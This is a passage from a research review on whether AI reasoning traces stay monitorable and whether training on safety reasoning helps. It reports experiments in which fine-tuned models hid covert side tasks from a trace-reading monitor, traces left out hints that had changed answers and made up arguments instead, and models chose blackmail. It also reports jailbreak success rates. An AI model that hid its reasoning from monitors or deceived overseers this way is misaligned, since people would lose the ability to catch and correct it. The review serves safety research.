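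The scores may depend partly on how a model habitually begins its traces. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that Qwen3-32B gives the word "Okay" a probability of more than 99% at the start of a trace, even when the prompt contains an instruction about the reasoning. A model told to use capitals or number each sentence has then failed by the first word. A low score caused by such failures is weak evidence about whether the model could leave something out later in the trace. The finding also suggests that SFT could raise scores quickly, because training on traces that begin differently would weaken the habit.

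In the METR experiment, training on only 240 edited traces raised the four models' average CoT-Control score from 2.9% to 8.8%, even though the training instructions came from a different benchmark. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh think the ability was already latent in the models because it took so little training to bring out. They note that they had not shown any loss of monitorability, and that a developer is unlikely to train for controllability directly.

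A developer might do so for privacy, though. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, wanted models to stop copying passwords and personal details into their traces, where an attacker might extract them. Their training data consisted mainly of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with the traces rewritten to follow instructions about format, style or type of reasoning, such as a bullet-point plan or the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the data concerned privacy. They trained separate add-on weights for the trace and the answer.

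When told not to reveal private information, the six resulting models scored about 22 percentage points higher on average than the originals on each of two privacy benchmarks, though they were sometimes less useful. This protects users by keeping details such as passwords out of the reasoning trace. But the models learned from style instructions to withhold specific content on request, and they could withhold other kinds of content the same way.

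Students can also pick up controllability from the teacher model that wrote their training traces. In a November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that students fine-tuned on a more controllable teacher's traces became more controllable. Safety datasets often contain traces that another model wrote, so a developer could pass on this property without editing any traces.

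The same study found the increase during RL in OpenAI's Astra-class models, but in the March tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on mathematics. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but the difference means a developer can't count on later RL to undo what SFT has taught.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), as summarized by Van Deventer and colleagues, found that training models on documents that describe a monitor can also lead the models to obfuscate their reasoning. They found that controllability helps predict when this happens.

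### The persona experiment

The most direct evidence that imitation can make traces less revealing comes from *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. The researchers collected 15,000 mathematics problems that required written reasoning and that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had solved correctly. They assigned each problem a persona, such as "a deadpan rail scheduler who likes hamburgers," and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the trace in that persona's voice while preserving the steps. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on prompts that named the persona, followed by the rewritten trace and the original answer. No example involved evading a monitor, and no persona was malicious.

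To test monitorability, the researchers put two tasks in one prompt, such as a mathematics problem as the main task and copying a line of text into another file as the side task. They gave the monitor, GPT-5.5, only the main task and the trace, and used it to detect whether the model was also working on something else. They set the monitor's threshold so that it falsely flagged about 5% of runs without a side task, and they counted a run as a miss only if the model had completed the side task.

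With no instruction to hide anything, g-mean² averaged 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the persona-trained one. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, the monitor caught roughly 99% of completed side tasks before persona training and 72% after it. An instruction to hide the side task lowered the persona-trained model's score to 0.22 but had relatively little effect on the original model's.

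The persona-trained model wrote shorter traces, which have less room to mention a side task. However, the gap remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length and when they gave the monitor more time to reason. With mathematics as the main task, the persona-trained model completed 32% of side tasks and the original completed 35%, so the gap was not simply due to more frequent failure.

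In one pair of runs, the models had to write a script that added the numbers from 1 to 100 and also saved a given line of text. The original model's trace discussed the text. The persona-trained model's trace was a few short notes about the sum, the folders and the output format, and it never mentioned the text, although the script saved it. This looks more like terseness than deception, because the prompt openly assigned both tasks and the model had no reason to think the second was a secret. A monitor that depends on the trace would still miss the side task.

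Fine-tuning made side tasks harder to detect, but less so when the model needed written reasoning to solve them. The researchers divided physics problems into 75 that the model never got right in 20 attempts without a trace and 50 that it got right at least once. The persona-trained model's g-mean² was 0.07 below the original's on the 75 that required a trace, compared with 0.16 on the other 50. Competitive programming problems also remained easy to detect as side tasks. So the fine-tuning mostly reduced the model's tendency to write about what it was doing, rather than its need to do so.

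The researchers repeated the training on Kimi-K2.6 and tested it as an agent in 17 environments that required many steps of tool use. One main task was to tidy up a company's spam filters, and the side task was to covertly delete certain emails. Without an instruction to hide, the persona-trained model was less monitorable in short runs, but its g-mean² approached 1 in longer ones. The original model's g-mean² stayed near 1 throughout, though most of its successful runs were long, so there is less data for comparing short runs.

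Prompting also partly reversed the loss, without further training. When the persona-trained gpt-oss-20b was prompted to report anything that influenced its answer, monitorability returned to about its original level on science questions with hints and exceeded it on another test. It fell slightly on a test where the influence was a stored memory about the user. The prompts named the kind of evidence the monitor was looking for, and the model had no incentive to disobey them. The researchers don't consider such prompts a reliable defense against a model that has an incentive to disobey.

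They also did not determine why training on personas had this effect. The omission that Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh noticed may be part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 added the personas to traces that the model had already written, so the original reasoning would not have mentioned them. If the rewritten traces didn't mention them either, the model was trained on up to 15,000 examples in which one part of the prompt changed the output but the trace didn't mention that part. This is a guess, and testing it would require a second dataset whose traces mention the persona.

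Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers wanted a highly controllable model, tried up to 500 training configurations, and used a controllability benchmark to help choose among them. The first version of the training also reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, to 1.3%, and the search for better settings raised it only to 43.3%. A developer with no interest in controllability might have abandoned the run because of the lost accuracy alone.

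### From mathematics to safety data

None of these fine-tuning experiments used traces about refusing harm or following rules. Such traces could have the opposite effect on some information that is useful for monitoring. Imitating many traces like the one in the earlier refusal example should make a model more likely to write down who owns an account and who has agreed to what. The f in p − f is high for these statements.

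Training traces probably contain few of the other statements that matter to a monitor. A developer collecting examples for a model to imitate would probably discard traces in which the model is tempted to comply with a harmful request, suspects a test or considers a shortcut. The monitor loses nothing if the fine-tuned model no longer has such thoughts. But the model may still act on them in some situations, having learned from thousands of examples to write traces that leave them out. The mathematics experiments make this more plausible, but they can't show how often it would happen.

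Controllability scores, which measure how well a model follows instructions about its trace, don't settle the question either. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight kinds of these instructions and on several monitorability tests. In one test, a monitor had to tell from the trace which physics theorems a model had used. On that test, models that were better at adding things to their traces or changing the style tended to be more monitorable, with rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at avoiding a given word tended to be less monitorable, with a correlation of −0.55. The pattern was weaker or absent on other tests. Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptive because they tested only twelve models and many of the scores were noisy or bunched near the top or bottom of the scale. They recommend reporting the ability to suppress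 content separately from the ability to add or restyle it.

That evidence comes from comparing existing models, which doesn't show how training will change any one of them. A developer therefore can't conclude from it that a safety dataset that teaches a fixed layout, such as restating a rule before applying it, is less risky than one whose traces avoid hazardous details. For example, the persona data taught only style, yet avoiding given words was among the skills that improved most.

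## Does safety reasoning decide the answer, or only accompany it?

A safety trace can contain everything a monitor checks for and still have no effect on the answer, as when a model immediately decides to refuse and only then writes its reasons. Researchers call such reasoning performative. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that is already confident of its answer but keeps writing apparent step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that confidence.

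A formula makes this idea easier to test. For a prompt x, the probability of a refusal is

P(refuse | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · P(refuse | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the traces z that the model might write. The first factor is how often the model writes a given trace, and the second is how often it refuses after writing it. If the second factor is the same for every trace, the reasoning is performative. Here are three invented prompts:

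| Prompt | Traces that argue for refusing | Refusals after such a trace | Refusals after a trace that argues for helping | Refusals overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| B | 99% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 99% | 2% | about 50% |

On prompt A, the trace doesn't affect the outcome. On prompt B, it determines the outcome, but nearly all traces support the same answer, so the outcome is as predictable as on prompt A. On prompt C, the trace also determines the outcome, and nobody can predict the outcome from the prompt.

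Researchers use three main tests. They can train a probe to predict the final decision from the model's activations before the trace begins, which would work equally well on A and B. They can cut the trace short or replace it and see whether the answer changes, which distinguishes A from B. Or they can add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint about the right answer. If the cue changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer, although the rest of the trace may still have contributed to it.

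Boppana and colleagues combined the first two tests on multiple-choice questions, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On questions that mostly required recall, both a probe and a forced early answer predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, long before a monitor could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, early predictions were much worse, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate as the monitor's. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for gpt-oss-120b. These results suggest that whether a model's reasoning is performative or genuine can depend on the question. Like the recall questions, most refusals don't need long reasoning, so performative reasoning is likely to occur there too.

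### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The prompts included harmful requests, most of them worded to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. Ri and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the result of the vote from the model's activations at the first token of the trace.

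The probes reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. For yes-or-no predictions, the probes' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliances) was 76% to 88%. The first word of the trace was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the activations. This signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

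The trace could still matter a lot, even with these figures. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 38, always complies with 38, and refuses or complies with the other 24 depending on what it writes in the trace. A probe that picks up only the model's usual response to each prompt would be right on the first 76 and on half of the other 24, which is 88% overall. That equals the best result of Ri and colleagues, yet the trace decides the outcome on almost a quarter of the prompts. It may also matter for the other 76, because some of them could be like prompt B.

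Early prediction was weaker in a 2025 study by Chan, Yong and Bach, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They used only harmful requests, and they tested models that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning data without further safety training. Their probe's F1 score for identifying safe answers was about 50 out of 100 before the trace began and rose steadily to 75–80 by the end. The probe predicted reliably only after about half the trace. Because the models, prompts and scores differ between the two studies, the gap doesn't show that safety training makes decisions form earlier.

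Chan and colleagues also compared probes on the model's activations with people and language models reading the reasoning traces. On one benchmark, the probe scored 69 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science students. Traces that looked safe sometimes led to harmful answers, and traces with harmful content sometimes led to refusals. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome that readers couldn't get from the text. Chan and colleagues caution that the relationship could be only a correlation, since a probe can detect a signal that plays no part in producing the answer.

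A third study, *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), places the decisive moment at the other end of the trace. It used a probe to give each position in the trace a refusal score. In models with poor safety records, the score rose during the reasoning and leveled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes the reasoning block, and the model complied. The safer models showed little or no drop.

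If the score measures an intention to refuse, these models drop that intention at the last moment. But Yin and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat answers, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful. A model could recognize the harm throughout without ever intending to refuse.

There is also some evidence that a model's stated reasons can form as it writes. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that choose between acting and abstaining, in cases where the type of intervention a model stated differed from the correct type. Before the base model's trace, a probe's predictions matched the stated type 26% of the time and the correct type 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. At the end of the trace, they matched the stated type 40% of the time and the correct type 20%. The pattern was less clear after RL for accuracy. The probe's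 predictions matched the stated type 51% of the time both before and after the reasoning, but the difference from the correct type's match rate was not statistically significant at either point.

### Cutting the trace short

To find out what the trace contributes, Ri and colleagues cut each trace after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and had the model answer from there. They drew eight answers from each cut trace and measured how much the answers disagreed using

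4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The result is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. For all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. A model that refuses 95% of the time scores 0.19.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly follows the direction set by the opening. But low disagreement at each cut isn't enough to show this, because a model that always refuses after a fifth of its trace and always complies after the whole trace would score 0 for disagreement at both points.

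Their comparison of answers with a full trace and answers with no trace is more informative. The majority decision stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The trace changed some decisions but didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a trace, three of the models tended to comply with more requests of both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

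Reasoning can therefore affect a decision without improving it. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short in two models with poor safety records, the models refused more often. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that reasoning models rarely explored harmful ideas in their traces, but when they did, their answers tended to become more harmful too, instead of returning to safety. That pattern alone doesn't prove that the trace caused the harmful answer, because the prompt may have led directly to both.

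### Where in the trace the decision forms

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) compares how much a model's answers to a prompt vary between reasoning traces and within a single trace. The researchers gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five traces for each, and drew five answers from each trace. A grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one trace for a prompt always leads to refusal and another always leads to full compliance, scores vary a lot across the prompt's answers but not at all among answers from the same trace.

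Holding the trace fixed reduced the variation in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused. The models therefore don't always decide before they start to reason. The early probes could still be highly accurate because many prompts led to the same outcome every time and a minority accounted for the variation.

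Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in a trace where the outcome was settled. They tested two of the models, using 32 prompts per model for which the choice of trace had changed the outcome. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In one case, two openings meant nearly the same thing, but the model refused in all 15 continuations of one and complied almost fully in the 15 continuations of the other. The same openings had broadly similar effects on another model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled more gradually.

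For the Llama model, then, the opening of the trace can decide the answer while the rest is performative. Ri and colleagues also tested SafePath, which starts the trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 49%. In gpt-oss-20b, each rate changed by only about four percentage points. The reminder had a large effect on Olmo's decisions, but it seems to have made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

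Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating traces may produce "reasoning that has the form of deliberation without its full function," which would be a serious problem for safety fine-tuning on written traces. But their comparison of gpt-oss-20b with the Llama model can't isolate the effect of imitation. gpt-oss-20b is larger, and OpenAI trained it with RL and taught it to reason about safety policies. Any of these differences could explain why its decisions are more gradual.

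### When a trace seems to change its mind

A trace that goes back and forth looks like deliberation. In the earlier email example, a model might write that it should decline, then that the user may have permission, then that it should decline. Ri and colleagues looked for such swings in four traces for each of 500 prompts. They had three other models label each sentence as neutral or as leaning toward refusal or compliance. Then they cut the trace before and after each swing and sampled 100 answers from each cut point.

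Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters occurred when the model was already giving the same decision at least 95% of the time. With 100 answers per cut, the test would miss a shift of a few percentage points, so swings without a significant effect may still have had a small one. The swings that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the text.

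Boppana and colleagues found more encouraging results on multiple-choice questions. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's expected answer. The difference could come from the type of task or how each team measured a change, but it means evidence of genuine reasoning about science questions doesn't automatically apply to refusals.

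Individual sentences can also mislead an overseer about a model's motives. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested four reasoning models in a scenario where they could resort to blackmail. Because a model may repeat a deleted idea later in its trace, the researchers resampled the trace until the idea stopped coming back. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans had more influence. An overseer who noticed the talk of self-preservation would have had good reason for alarm, but that talk would have explained little of the model's decision.

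### Cues that the trace leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) reports the best-known cue experiments. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more troubling hints, including a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

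The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Deciding what counts as a mention takes judgment, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that both models often left out a hint that had changed their answers.

Anthropic also used RL to reward an earlier version of Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, which should have made it rely more on its reasoning. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate RL experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time but mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most of the test environments. It often made up an argument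 for the wrong answer instead.

That experiment rewarded choosing the hinted answer, not concealing the hint, yet the traces revealed far less than those of the unpenalized model that Baker and colleagues trained. Part of the difference may be that choosing a hinted letter takes almost no planning, unlike rigging tests in a program. Anthropic notes that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and that it might be harder for models to omit their real reasons on tasks that do require one. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about refusals.

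### Correct answers with invalid traces

A trace can omit a cause of the answer, or it can contain an argument that doesn't support the answer. In addition to the experiment with mismatched traces, Puduppully and colleagues trained one of their small mathematics models only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. The training created no incentive for concealment and involved no monitor. They then tested the model on longer problems.

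| Operations in the problem | Correct answers (of 4,096) | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of these invalid traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic. They failed only when compared with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A monitor that checked the calculations but not where the numbers came from would have approved them.

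An invalid trace can still help a model reach the right answer. In another run, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. So checking whether a trace makes sense doesn't show whether it contributes to the answer.

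The amount of training can also matter. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that correct answers with wrong traces were most common midway through ordinary training, when models had found a shortcut to the answer but hadn't yet learned the procedure. The gap between answer accuracy and trace accuracy closed later in training. Puduppully and colleagues doubled their model's training and still found invalid traces behind correct answers on the longer problems, so more training may fix the problem on familiar tasks but not on harder ones.

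### Before and after training on safety traces

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers tested without training them further. Yamaguchi, Yin and Chan and their colleagues compared different models, so their results can't show how training on safety traces changes a given model. Ri and colleagues compared four models before and after such training. They trained each model with several published methods, then repeated the probe test and the count of swings.

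The results depended on whether the model was trained on its own traces. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, the probe could predict the outcome at the first token about as well as before, and the traces contained fewer swings, both those that affected the answer and those that didn't. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from an outside source, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. They also reduced the total number of swings, but the number that affected the answer stayed about the same.

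Ri and colleagues conclude that neither approach reliably makes the reasoning more deliberative. The results for outside traces are slightly more encouraging, since the outcome became harder to predict in advance and most of the swings that disappeared had been empty. But a decision can also become harder to predict because it has become more erratic.

Counting swings can also miss deliberation that affects the answer. A trace that considers the evidence once and reaches a decision contains no swing, even if the model would have decided differently without the trace. Fine-tuning on clear, well-organized safety traces could make such traces more common, and the count would fall whether or not they affected the model's decisions. A better test would be to repeat the comparison between full traces and no traces both before and after training.

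*RFEval* (2026) altered models' reasoning and checked whether their later reasoning and answers changed accordingly. It found that RL focused on correct answers and output format can make the connection between trace and answer less reliable, although this training didn't involve safety traces. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes training that aims to make the answer depend more on the trace.

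The comparison by Ri and colleagues also lacks a control group. They fine-tuned their models on both safety traces and the answers that followed, but a model can learn to refuse early from the answers alone. Isolating the effect of the traces would require fine-tuning a second copy of the same model on the same prompts and answers without the reasoning.

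## Does training on reasons make safe behavior carry over to new situations?

Training a model on reasoning traces may change its behavior even if the traces it later writes have no effect on its answers. The reasons in the training examples could change what the model learns about when to refuse, and so how it handles requests unlike any it trained on (out-of-distribution requests). The main argument for supervising safety reasoning is that it might improve behavior on these requests, and several groups have tested this.

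### Why a bare refusal can teach the wrong rule

Suppose a training example contains only a request for a way into a neighbor's email account and a refusal. The example fits both the rule "don't help anyone into an account without the owner's permission" and the rule "refuse requests about getting into email accounts." The two rules lead to different behavior only on new requests. A model that learned the second rule would refuse to help a user locked out of their own account, and it might help someone who wants to watch through a neighbor's doorbell camera. Including a reasoning trace that mentions the missing permission favors the first rule.

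A developer could also separate the two rules with more examples, but would have to do the same for a great many similar confusions. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models trained on labeled examples have to infer the standard behind the labels, which takes a lot of data and leaves the decision boundary in the wrong places.

OpenAI's other argument is that a trace helps when the model is in use, because a chat model without one has to respond at once, even to a request that takes some working out. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a message by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asks the model to reply without revealing what it decoded. The reasoning model o1 decodes the message in its trace, finds a request for payment methods that the police can't follow, considers OpenAI's policy and refuses. The trace helps here because the model can't recognize the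 harm until it has decoded the message.

The two arguments lead to different predictions about how the model behaves when it answers without writing a trace. If reasons help because they point to the right rule during training, the model should still behave better. If they help because the model practices working through hard cases, the benefit should shrink.

### How deliberative alignment works

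OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. The method starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI gives this model a request x and the written safety rules r for that kind of request, and the model produces a trace z and an answer y. For the email request, the trace might cite a rule against helping people get into other people's accounts, note that the request doesn't mention permission, and end with a decision to decline.

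A second model, which also has the rules, grades these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes on what is left. The examples come from

p₀(z, y | r, x)

where p₀ is the helpful-only model, while SFT raises

log p(z, y | x)

The rules r appear only in the first expression. To lower its loss, the model being trained has to produce from the request alone what the helpful-only model produced with the rules in its context, so it has to learn what the rules require. Researchers call this context distillation. The loss covers both the trace and the answer.

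The same grading model then supplies the reward for RL. According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, the grader receives the trace when it filters examples for SFT but only the request and the final answer during RL. OpenAI hid the trace from the grader during RL to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

| Stage | What the model sees | What the grader sees | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
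| Writing examples | Rules and request | Nothing yet | The rules shape what the trace discusses |
| Filtering | Nothing | Rules, request, trace and answer | Poor traces drop out of the data |
| SFT | Request only | Nothing | The remaining traces become more likely |
| RL | Request only | Rules, request and answer | Traces that lead to approved answers become more likely |

The method therefore combines process supervision with outcome supervision. Hiding the trace during RL removes the most direct pressure on it, but the filter has already applied some pressure.

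OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that o1 generalized well to safety scenarios outside its training distribution. However, o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the written rules contributed.

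An ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributed, comes closer to answering that. According to the original paper's introduction, reprinted in English on the Chinese page *LLMs之o3*, the ablations showed that process supervision (the SFT stage) gives the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and outcome-based RL then refines that reasoning. This is evidence that both stages matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because removing the SFT stage also removes the answers the model trains on in that stage.

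### Objections to deliberative alignment

The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that OpenAI had tested the method with jailbreaks designed for models without this training. Attackers who know that a model reasons about its rules can target that reasoning. He expected the method to work well for everyday content policy but worried about relying on it for anything more. In his view, it helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but it would also help a model with bad aims pursue them more carefully. He thought that, at most, it prevents deception that breaks the written rules.

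In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, used deliberative alignment to train models to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. This creates a problem that training on content policy doesn't. An overseer would normally read a model's trace to find out whether it is scheming, but this training teaches the model what a trace about scheming should contain. A trace in which the model cites the rule against covert action and promises to follow it is therefore weaker evidence that the model isn't scheming than the same text from a model that nobody trained to write it.

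Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* similarly objects that a more capable model may treat the scratchpad as one more behavior to get right, in which case training on it wouldn't shape how the model thinks as intended. BlueDot argues that if the traces selected for training don't show how the model reached its conclusions, the developer can't be sure which behavior the training reinforces.

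*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested deliberative alignment with seven teacher models and six students. It found some evidence that a student can learn its teacher's pattern of safety reasoning and still retain unsafe behavior from its own base model.

The form of the rules may also matter. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that a model generalizes better from varied cases than from a fixed list of rules. Its method, CADA, has the model generate safety scenarios and applies RL to its reasoning about them. CADA reduced harmful answers on several benchmarks and also reduced refusals of harmless requests, without reducing general ability. If that result holds up, training on traces that quote a rule does not necessarily teach a model when the rule applies.

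### Plain refusals against refusals with reasons

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding reasons to refusal training, using two of Meta's Llama base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals, and another on the same pool of requests with step-by-step safety reasoning before the refusal. Both versions also trained on 30,000 helpful examples.

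The method resembles deliberative alignment without the RL. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning with a set of guidelines in its prompt. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. The team removed the guidelines from the prompt before training. The guidelines mostly described how to reason: break the problem into steps, reflect on each step, score its safety from 0 to 1, and base the final answer on the scores.

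The tests used harmful requests disguised in four ways that didn't appear in the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of request | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Role-play in a supposed cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
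| Rephrased as a question about the past | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasive argument | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

Training on plain refusals worked almost as well as training on reasoning when requests were undisguised. With reasoning, the average attack success rate across the four disguises fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. A developer who tested only undisguised requests would have seen little benefit from training on reasons.

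Wang and colleagues explain the gap with an informal bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on one kind of data works on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_test is the error rate on disguised requests, ε_train is the error rate on training requests, d measures how differently the model represents the two kinds internally, and λ is unavoidable error. Training on plain refusals already makes ε_train small, so a high error rate on disguised requests must come from d or λ. In plots of the models' internal activations, the refusal-trained model's representations of disguised attacks overlapped with those of ordinary helpful requests. After training on reasoning, nearly all the attacks were clearly separate from helpful requests and closer to undisguised harmful ones.

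To argue that λ was not the problem, the researchers drew many answers to each attack and counted the attack as a failure if at least one answer was safe. With 64 answers, attack success rates against the 8-billion-parameter refusal-trained model fell to between 5% and 32%. They conclude that the model already has the knowledge to refuse, but that plain refusal training doesn't reliably get the model to use it. This measure is lenient, because a model that refuses only 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of refusing at least once in 64 tries. The result shows that the model will sometimes refuse most of these attacks, but not that it understood the requests.

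### Which parts of the reasoning helped

An ablation on a smaller dataset suggests that reasoning alone does little to prevent jailbreaks. With training on plain refusals, 31.5% of the jailbreak prompts collected online succeeded. Adding step-by-step reasoning lowered this only to 30%. Adding reflection and safety scores brought it down to 11%, and requiring the model to consult its scores before answering brought it to 4.5%. In one example, a model with reflection but without that last requirement gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0, which would have alerted a monitor, and then supplied the harmful answer anyway.

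Yet on the cipher attack, step-by-step reasoning without any scores produced nearly all of the reduction, cutting the success rate from 50% to 2.5%. Perhaps the cipher confuses a model that has to respond immediately but not one that restates the request first, while a role-play prompt still works after the model restates it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The source of the reasoning also mattered, and training on bad reasoning can evidently be worse than training on none. When a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the training traces, 18% of undisguised requests succeeded, compared with 3.5% after training on plain refusals written by GPT-4o. More detailed guidelines, covering things like the user's intent and the role a prompt asks the model to play, lowered the 18% to 2%.

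A further test used PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 94% of the time after refusal training and 58% after reasoning training. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks used an invented role or scenario, so they added a new guideline about this to the prompt. The success rate then fell to 4% for the reasoning-trained model but only to 84% for the refusal-trained one. Because they wrote the guideline after seeing the failures, 4% isn't a fair estimate for new attacks. It is more interesting that only the reasoning-trained model benefited much from the guideline.

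Training on the reasoning did not appear to reduce general ability. Average scores on programming, mathematics and tool use rose from 49.1% to 51.4% for the smaller model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the larger one. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, an 8-billion-parameter model with this training responded appropriately 92% of the time, compared with 95% for Meta's own chat version.

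Two earlier methods, LAT and RR, also produce this kind of generalization. They act on the model's internal representations and don't need written reasoning. When each method was applied to the same Llama model, persuasive attacks succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, 2% after LAT and 4% after RR. The LAT model was more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on reasons, because two other things differed. The final answers weren't identical, since an answer written after reasoning often explains the harm or suggests a lawful alternative. Also, only one model reasoned before answering at test time. Testing the reasoning-trained model without letting it reason first would show whether the benefit came from what it learned in training or from reasoning before it answered.

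### How much reasoning does a refusal need?

Wang and colleagues started with base models that did not already reason before answering. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four existing reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each version of their training data contained 1,000 harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreak templates and 100 harmless requests. The versions differed in the reasoning that came before the refusals.

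They then tested the models on 50 new harmful questions in three forms: undisguised, rewritten as persuasive arguments, and used in PAIR attacks. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, and their accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The percentages below are averages over the four models.

| Training data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics and programming |
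|---|---|---|---|
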